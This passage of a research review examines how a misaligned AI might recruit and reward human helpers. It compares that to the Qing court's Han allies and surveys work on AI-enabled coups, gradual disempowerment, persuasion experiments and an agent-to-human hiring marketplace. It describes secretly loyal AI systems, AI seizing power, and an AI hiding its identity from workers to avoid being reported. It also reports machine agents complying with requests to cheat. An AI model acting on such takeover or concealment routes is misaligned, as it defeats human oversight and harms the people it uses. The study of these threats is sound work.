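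A person helping an AI could also ask for payment in advance, but a reliable trustee would be harder to find. A foundation or a court could protect him only if it could still resist the AI after the AI had won. A company that broke its promises to an AI, by contrast, would still have to answer to courts and journalists.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people should keep their promises to AIs, even though they do not expect AIs to keep promises in return. They object to users who offered ChatGPT $2,000 for a more thorough answer without meaning to pay.

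### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

People who never helped an AI could also lose protection, because much of their safety comes from rulers' need for human labour. Davidson and colleagues examine how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize control of a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In 1973, for example, two senior US justice department officials left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups.

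A leader with AI soldiers and officials who obeyed only him would not have to persuade anyone. An army might rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which to put first. The head of an AI company might order its systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and those successors could eventually control weapons. A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

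The coup's supporters would be in danger too. Davidson and colleagues point out that the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. The ruler might not be safe either. If his AI systems were secretly misaligned, they might later take power for themselves, in which case he would have been their ally without knowing it.

These scenarios all require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and most also require governments and armies to use it widely. Davidson and colleagues believe that safeguards could make such coups very unlikely. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. The Qing divided command of the Green Standard Army for a similar reason, but only to restrain its generals, whereas these proposals would also restrain the ruler.

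Like the declining ally in Fearon's model, soldiers and officials could best resist before their replacements arrived. To resist that early, they would have to recognise the danger in what might look like ordinary new equipment.

### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

People could lose the same protection without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and workers spend much of what they earn on things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out the law, so they have reason to educate citizens and listen to them. If AI did most of this work, that reason would weaken, even if no AI was trying to take power.

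Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Citizens of these states tend to participate less in politics. Their rulers still need soldiers and powerful families, and share the wealth with them to keep them loyal. A government with AI soldiers might not need to share it with anyone.

People can have protections that don't depend on their usefulness. Many states support pensioners and severely disabled people who pay little tax, but these people often have votes, working relatives and the sympathy of officials. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken people's economic, political and cultural influence at the same time, so that they could not use one kind to defend the others.

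A recruit could become poor even if the AI kept its promise. The AI might give him a fixed income for life, but if AI-run businesses then competed for land and energy, food and housing might cost more than he could afford. Many Qing bannermen likewise became poor while keeping their status.

### How division weakens resistance

In *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose power because others no longer need them. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) examines why people who face a common threat often fail to unite against it. It focuses mainly on AI replacing workers, but its mathematical model also covers other conflicts, including the Napoleonic Wars.

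The model has two sides. The human side has m equal parts, and the side that wants AI to replace people has n. The second side's total strength is s times the first's. They fight a series of battles, one part against another, and the chance of winning each battle depends on the strength of the two parts. The human side wins the conflict if it gets n battles ahead, and loses if it falls m battles behind. Writing x for sm/n, its chance of winning the conflict is

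q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) if x is exactly 1.

Suppose the replacement side is twice as strong (s = 2) and has two parts. A united human side has a 33 per cent chance of winning. This falls to 20 per cent if the human side splits in two, and to 6 per cent if it splits in four. If the replacement side instead had four parts with the same total strength, a united human side's chance would rise to 52 per cent.

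Staying united is the human side's best choice only against a strong opponent. If the replacement side had two parts but only a fifth of the human side's strength, the human side would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 96 per cent by splitting in two. Each human part could still win most of its battles, and the replacement side would need a larger lead to win the conflict.

Park and Tegmark then assume that each member loses something by uniting and that any member can veto it. Suppose that winning would bring a member 3 units of benefit a year, and that joining two parts into one would raise the chance of winning from 20 to 33 per cent but lose each member 5 units. A patient member who values the future benefits of winning at 20 years' worth expects to gain 8 units, more than the 5 lost, and agrees. A short-sighted member who values them at only two years' worth expects to gain 0.8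 and refuses.

Members may also refuse to unite because they underestimate the harm, think defeat is certain or think victory is certain. Others refuse because they expect to benefit if the other side wins. Park and Tegmark call these members collaborationist, and such a member would veto unity even if it required no sacrifice from him. An AI could gain such a recruit merely by persuading him that he would be better off under its rule, even if he would not be.

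The veto makes a single recruit more damaging than usual, since most movements can act without everyone's consent. Park and Tegmark support the model with selected cases and call this evidence preliminary. The Qing war in the south fits the model only partly, because Kangxi tried to keep the other two princes from joining Wu Sangui and succeeded with Shang Kexi but not with Geng Jingzhong.

### The Qing comparison stage by stage

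The Qing court and its Han allies could marry into each other's families, which an AI and its helpers could not do. These marriages did not always protect the allies. Shang Zhilong's marriage probably helped his family, but Wu Yingxiong's did not save him. On the other hand, an AI would have no young heir to protect from powerful generals. It might not attack a helper with no power, because it would have nothing to fear from him, but he could still suffer if it took resources he needed to live.

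| Stage | Where the comparison holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The Manchus needed outsiders who knew guns and government; an AI might need people with hands, legal standing or access | Han defectors knew whom they served, but an AI's helpers might not, and so could not judge the risk or bargain over it |
| Reward | Both could offer wealth, position and promises of later favour | Manchus and Han were the same species and could have children together, which gave some allies a family claim on the court |
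| Constraint | Both would be safer if their helpers were dependent and divided | Han officers knew one another and petitioned the khan, while an AI's helpers might not know that others existed |
| Removal of individual allies | Helpers lose value when substitutes appear | The Manchus needed 40 to 100 years to train substitutes, but an AI could copy a skill as fast as it could find computers to run the copies |
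| Doing without a whole people | Both would depend at first on a much larger population | The Qing always needed Han farmers, taxpayers and clerks, but an AI with enough robots might need no people at all |

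## Experiments and field observation of people acting for AI systems

Researchers can already partly test whether an AI could find human helpers. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people respond differently to instructions, advice and appeals from AI than to the same ones from other people. A website where software can hire human workers also opened in February 2026, and two research projects have examined its listings. The experiments mostly involve small sums and harmless acts, and the listings contain little information about what happened after someone applied. From both, we learn something about how an AI might recruit and reward people, but almost nothing about how it would treat them later.

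### Orders from an AI supervisor

Employees seem less willing to do wrong on an AI's orders than on a person's. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, found this consistently across four experiments with 1,701 people. The first experiment linked the difference to how much of a mind people thought their supervisor had. The next two varied that impression, one using two AI supervisors and the other using two human ones. In the fourth, participants had a financial incentive and still resisted the AI more. Age and a general tendency to comply without objecting also affected how people reacted.

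People also take less notice of an AI that asks them to behave well, so their resistance to unethical requests may not be a moral defence against bad machines. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, attribute the lower compliance to people worrying less about what an AI thinks of them. Compliance rose when the AI seemed more human, or when the participant tended to see human qualities in machines. If they are right, an AI supervisor has less authority whatever it asks for, and a more humanlike one could regain some of it.

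A third experiment found almost no difference. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign changed, which happened after 12 seconds, so following it cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others read that a person had. In the first group, 64.3 per cent followed it, as did 63.9 per cent of the second. With groups of about equal size, a true gap of some six percentage points could have gone undetected, but probably not a much bigger one.

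The two results are compatible if an AI lacks only the authority a person gains by watching and judging others. Nobody was watching the coins, so a human rule-setter had no such advantage over an AI. The participants also knew that researchers had given them the rule, so some may have been obeying the researchers regardless of who had supposedly written it. A pointless rule also differs from an unethical order, which people have a reason to refuse.

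Suri and colleagues also asked participants how close they felt to the rule-setter. Those who felt closer were more inclined to comply when they expected others to, whether the rule-setter was an AI or a human. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that someone attached to a chatbot might follow it more readily than these averages imply.

Human helpers also refuse quite often when the request is openly dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people instructed human or machine agents in a task where cheating increased earnings. Machine agents overwhelmingly complied with requests to cheat fully. Human agents were much more likely to stay honest, although they earned money by following instructions. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with the researchers, puts full compliance among the human agents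 at about 25 to 40 per cent. An AI seeking dishonest work would therefore have reason to give it to other machines, or to keep its human helpers from understanding it.

### Moral advice, and who gets the blame

An AI can influence people without giving orders. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Others joined a video call with six people working for the researchers, who all gave the same unpopular answer. The rest heard recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, which gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The supposed AI swayed people about as much as the human majority did when it gave reasons, and less when it didn't.

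This result deserves little weight by itself. Each group had only about 40 people, too few to show that two effects are equal. The measure of conformity is also confusing, because the paper counts a person's answers as conforming when they are close to those predicted from the control group, even though that group had nobody to conform to.

The gap between what people said and what they wrote is easier to interpret. In the human-majority group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from what the same people entered on a private form, compared with 2.6 per cent with the reasoning AI. People went along with the majority aloud but kept their own opinion, whereas those who agreed with the AI seem to have meant it. So even if the two kinds of pressure affected what people said equally, they may have affected what people believed quite differently.

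*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) compared AI-written and human-written advice in a task where people could earn more by lying. People lied more after reading advice that encouraged lying, and they followed the AI's advice about as much as the human advice.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested how far people who act selfishly on an AI's advice can share the blame with it. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending one of these options. Then 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

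Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice that someone had made without advice. They spent about a fifth less, 4.34 points, if the person had received selfish advice, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment. After selfish advice, the averages were 4.33 points for AI and 4.35 for a human. Evaluators held selfish people more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them more.

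A one-fifth reduction in the penalty gives little protection to a helper who knowingly did what an AI suggested. The stakes in the experiment were a few pounds, and real courts and colleagues would consider many other factors. The experiment also does not test the stronger excuse, that the helper did not know what he was taking part in, because the evaluators knew that each person had understood the choice.

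### From changing minds to getting people to act

Most studies of AI persuasion measure only opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as electoral reform or the treatment of farm animals. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and 19.7 points in March 2026, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. It also moved some money towards the organisations behind the petitions.

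The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Of the eight persuasion methods in the second experiment, the one that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

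This would mean that an AI looking for helpers could put sympathisers to work more easily than it could convert opponents. Hong Taiji's experience was similar. Kong Youde and Geng Zhongming were already fugitives from the Ming when they offered him their cannon.

Giving a signature takes a minute, but a useful helper would have to stay willing for much longer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recontacted their participants months later. Their earlier sessions had compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In the last experiment, participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 fundraisers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The table shows effects relative to a neutral conversation.

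| Outcome | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Change of opinion straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Change of opinion five to ten months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Extra donation straight after the conversation | 21.3p | 6.6p |
| Effect on a new donation about four and a half months later | None detectable | None detectable |

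The AI raised over three times as much extra money as the professionals, but its effect on the donors was no longer detectable when they faced a second request. A single conversation can evidently persuade someone to do something small without making them a supporter. Regular conversations over months, or a conversation just before each request, might do more, but neither team tested these.

The AI's advantage over people seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A potential helper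 could therefore feel well informed after such a conversation and still be wrong about what he was being asked to support.

Researchers paid people to talk in all these trials, so it is unclear how many would have such conversations by choice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* raises the same concern about earlier work, in which long conversations full of information were the most persuasive. The acts in these trials also required little sacrifice. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller sacrifice than risking a job or a prison sentence.

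### A marketplace where software can hire people

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hire people. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. Each listing gives a task, a price and the number of workers wanted, and people apply. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February.

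Of these, 99 listings, or 32.7 per cent, came through programmatic channels, which let software post without anyone using the website. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this share as a minimum, because a program can also operate a web browser. The share does not show that an AI chose to post any of them. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". That is too fast for someone typing each one, but a person could have written a simple script to post them.

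A few listings look more like the work of an agent acting alone. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a programming tool, offered seven software and design jobs. Another account posted a job delivering a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a person behind either account. In a third listing, the poster claimed to need a body and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell. It drew 31 applications, so some people were apparently willing to work for a poster that presented itself as an AI, whether or not it was one.

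Most workers had no reliable way of knowing whether a requester was a human or an AI. The site's requester-type field was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Requesters could also change their display names.

The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings, and more than a third of listings offered less than $10. These are advertised prices, not earnings. Mehta and Deshkumar also judged a minority of listings to be abusive, mostly for fraud, impersonation, manipulating social media or collecting information for unclear purposes. They count 35 such listings in their table of categories but 51 in their test of automatic filters, so the share was between 12 and 17 per cent. Simple filters would have caught most of these, but the site seemed to have none in its first weeks.

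People applied in large numbers for very little work. The paper's text gives 50,953 applications, but its breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. The percentages beside the breakdown fit the lower number, so the higher one may be a typing error. The listings had places for 12,049 workers, about one for every 45 people registered, so a worker on this site had almost nothing to bargain with, unlike a Han gunner in the 1630s.

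### Evidence of non-payment

The paper is inconsistent about how many places were filled. It states that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4 per cent, had found some or all of their workers. This cannot be right, since 168 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The same paragraph of the paper divides the 295 into groups of filled places, 194 of which belonged to nine listings. The 295 are therefore almost certainly places, which would be 2.4 per cent of the 12,049 places listed.

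Even that disagrees with another table in the paper, where the overall rate is 0.8 per cent, or roughly 96 places, and no channel exceeds 1.1 per cent. The data do not show which figure is correct, but on either one, requesters filled very few of the places they advertised. Even on the higher figure, there were at least a hundred applications for every place filled.

Most people who answer any popular advertisement hear nothing, so a low rate of hiring is not evidence of cheating. Mehta and Deshkumar have two better reasons for suspicion. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. And when one of the researchers applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent a screenshot as proof, the requester never accepted the application or paid. The site held payments in escrow until the work was complete, but this protected only workers whom a requester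 had formally accepted, so a requester could get the work done at the application stage and owe nothing.

Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that requesters exploited this gap widely and systematically, but one unpaid test is not enough to support that. They had no access to payment records or private messages, and some of the 35 requesters may have paid outside the site, posted a listing as a trial, or closed it because they no longer needed anyone. A reporter who looked for work on the site also earned nothing, but two cases are too few to establish a rate. It is well established that the site allowed non-payment, but much less clear how often it happened.

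There is also no sign that software cheated workers more than people did, and the unpaid job could have come from either. A helper can lose out for ordinary reasons, such as a badly designed payment system, without anyone having planned to betray him. This is another reason for a helper to ask for payment in advance.

### The proof that listings demanded

Workers often had to reveal a lot about themselves. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings visible on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Two coders read each listing, and a third settled disagreements. Of these listings, 779 offered a task, and the rest were advertisements and similar posts. Among the 779, 37.1 per cent required a photograph as proof, 30.9 per cent required evidence of the worker's identity, and 24.4 per cent required the use or verification of an online account.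 About a fifth required the worker to report back or be available on several occasions.

YeckehZaare combined these demands into a score from 0 to 5, and 56.2 per cent of the listings scored 4 or 5. A high score is less alarming than it sounds because any request for proof of identity puts a listing at 4 or above, and YeckehZaare did not ask workers how burdensome they found the demands. The individual requirements are more informative than the score, since the high-scoring listings combined them in 154 different ways.

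Almost half of the tasks (48.5 per cent) involved doing something in the physical world, whereas nearly 92 per cent of listings in February had allowed remote work. The site may have changed in three months, but the studies also measured different things. The February figure comes from a setting that requesters chose, while the later coders read what each task involved. A task can be both remote and physical, as when someone photographs a street near his home for a requester on another continent. The later measure is probably the better guide to how much of the demand was for physical work.

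By May, 72 of the 779 listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, so some workers had a warning. Of these 72, 75 per cent required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of listings with a human label. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis, because the 72 listings came from only 20 display names and the comparison was chosen after looking at the data. The labels are also unreliable, as the February listings showed.

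A worker who answered one of these listings by sending proof of his identity to an anonymous requester might find it hard to withdraw or complain if the next task was worse. The Qing court held its generals' sons in Beijing, but the generals knew who had this leverage over them. YeckehZaare studied only what listings asked for, so the study gives no evidence that any requester used workers' information against them. More than half of the 779 listings had been cancelled by the time of the study, and some may never have had a worker.

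### Users who take up a chatbot's cause

People hired for $25 have no particular loyalty to whoever is paying. The closest thing to loyalty in the reports involves chatbot personas, the characters that a chatbot can adopt over a long series of conversations. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes users who had begun to promote such a persona's apparent interests. They published its writings, argued for the rights of AI systems, and shared text that others could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar character. Most of the cases involved GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

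The behaviour is fairly well established, because much of it took place in public forums, but why people acted this way is much less certain. Lopez collected striking examples, but they don't show how common such behaviour was among the many millions of chatbot users, or whether similar users would otherwise have taken up another cause. Chatbots also tend to build on what users bring to the conversation, so someone drawn to mystical ideas may have supplied much of the persona himself. Some users may have been playing a part, and because the chatbots wrote many of the posts, it is hard to tell how much the users believed.

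The word "parasitic" suggests something that spreads at its host's expense, but spreading doesn't require a plan. A chain letter spreads because it contains instructions to copy it. Similarly, personas that happened to encourage sharing would become more visible than those that did not, even if no model had a lasting aim. To show that a model was recruiting, researchers would need evidence that it pursued the same goal across separate conversations and used its followers to advance it. The experiments make it plausible that a chatbot could get a sympathetic user to act, and that a user who felt close to it would be more likely to do so. But the experiments, the personas and the marketplace do not show a misaligned AI building a loyal following.

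### Knowing and unknowing service

The obedience experiments seem to conflict with the evidence from the marketplace. Employees were reluctant to follow an AI's unethical instructions, yet abusive listings on RentAHuman attracted many applicants, including 87 for one fraudulent job. The simplest explanation is that the applicants thought they were dealing with a person. Reluctance to obey an AI can protect people only if they know an AI is giving the orders. Pay may matter too, as may self-selection, since people who sign up for odd jobs have already decided to take work from strangers.

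A worker can also know who employs him without knowing what the work is for. Several listings asked people to phone a public institution, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address. The caller understood the task but could not have said who wanted the information or why. The petition experiments were a milder case, since participants knew what they were signing but the chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade them.

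Only a helper who knows he is serving an AI can bargain with it, as the Han officers did with Hong Taiji, or decide to report it. An AI could hire unknowing workers cheaply and replace them easily, but they would owe it nothing and might go to the police if they found out.

Nearly all the evidence on people who knowingly work for an AI comes from experiments in which the AI was harmless, and some of these used no real AI. None of the experiments asked people to help a system they knew was acting against its developers, or tested what people do when they discover halfway through a job that their employer is an AI. Lanz and colleagues' results suggest that some people would stop at that point if the work was unethical. Whether they would also tell anyone matters more, because a hidden AI could survive losing a worker more easily than being reported.
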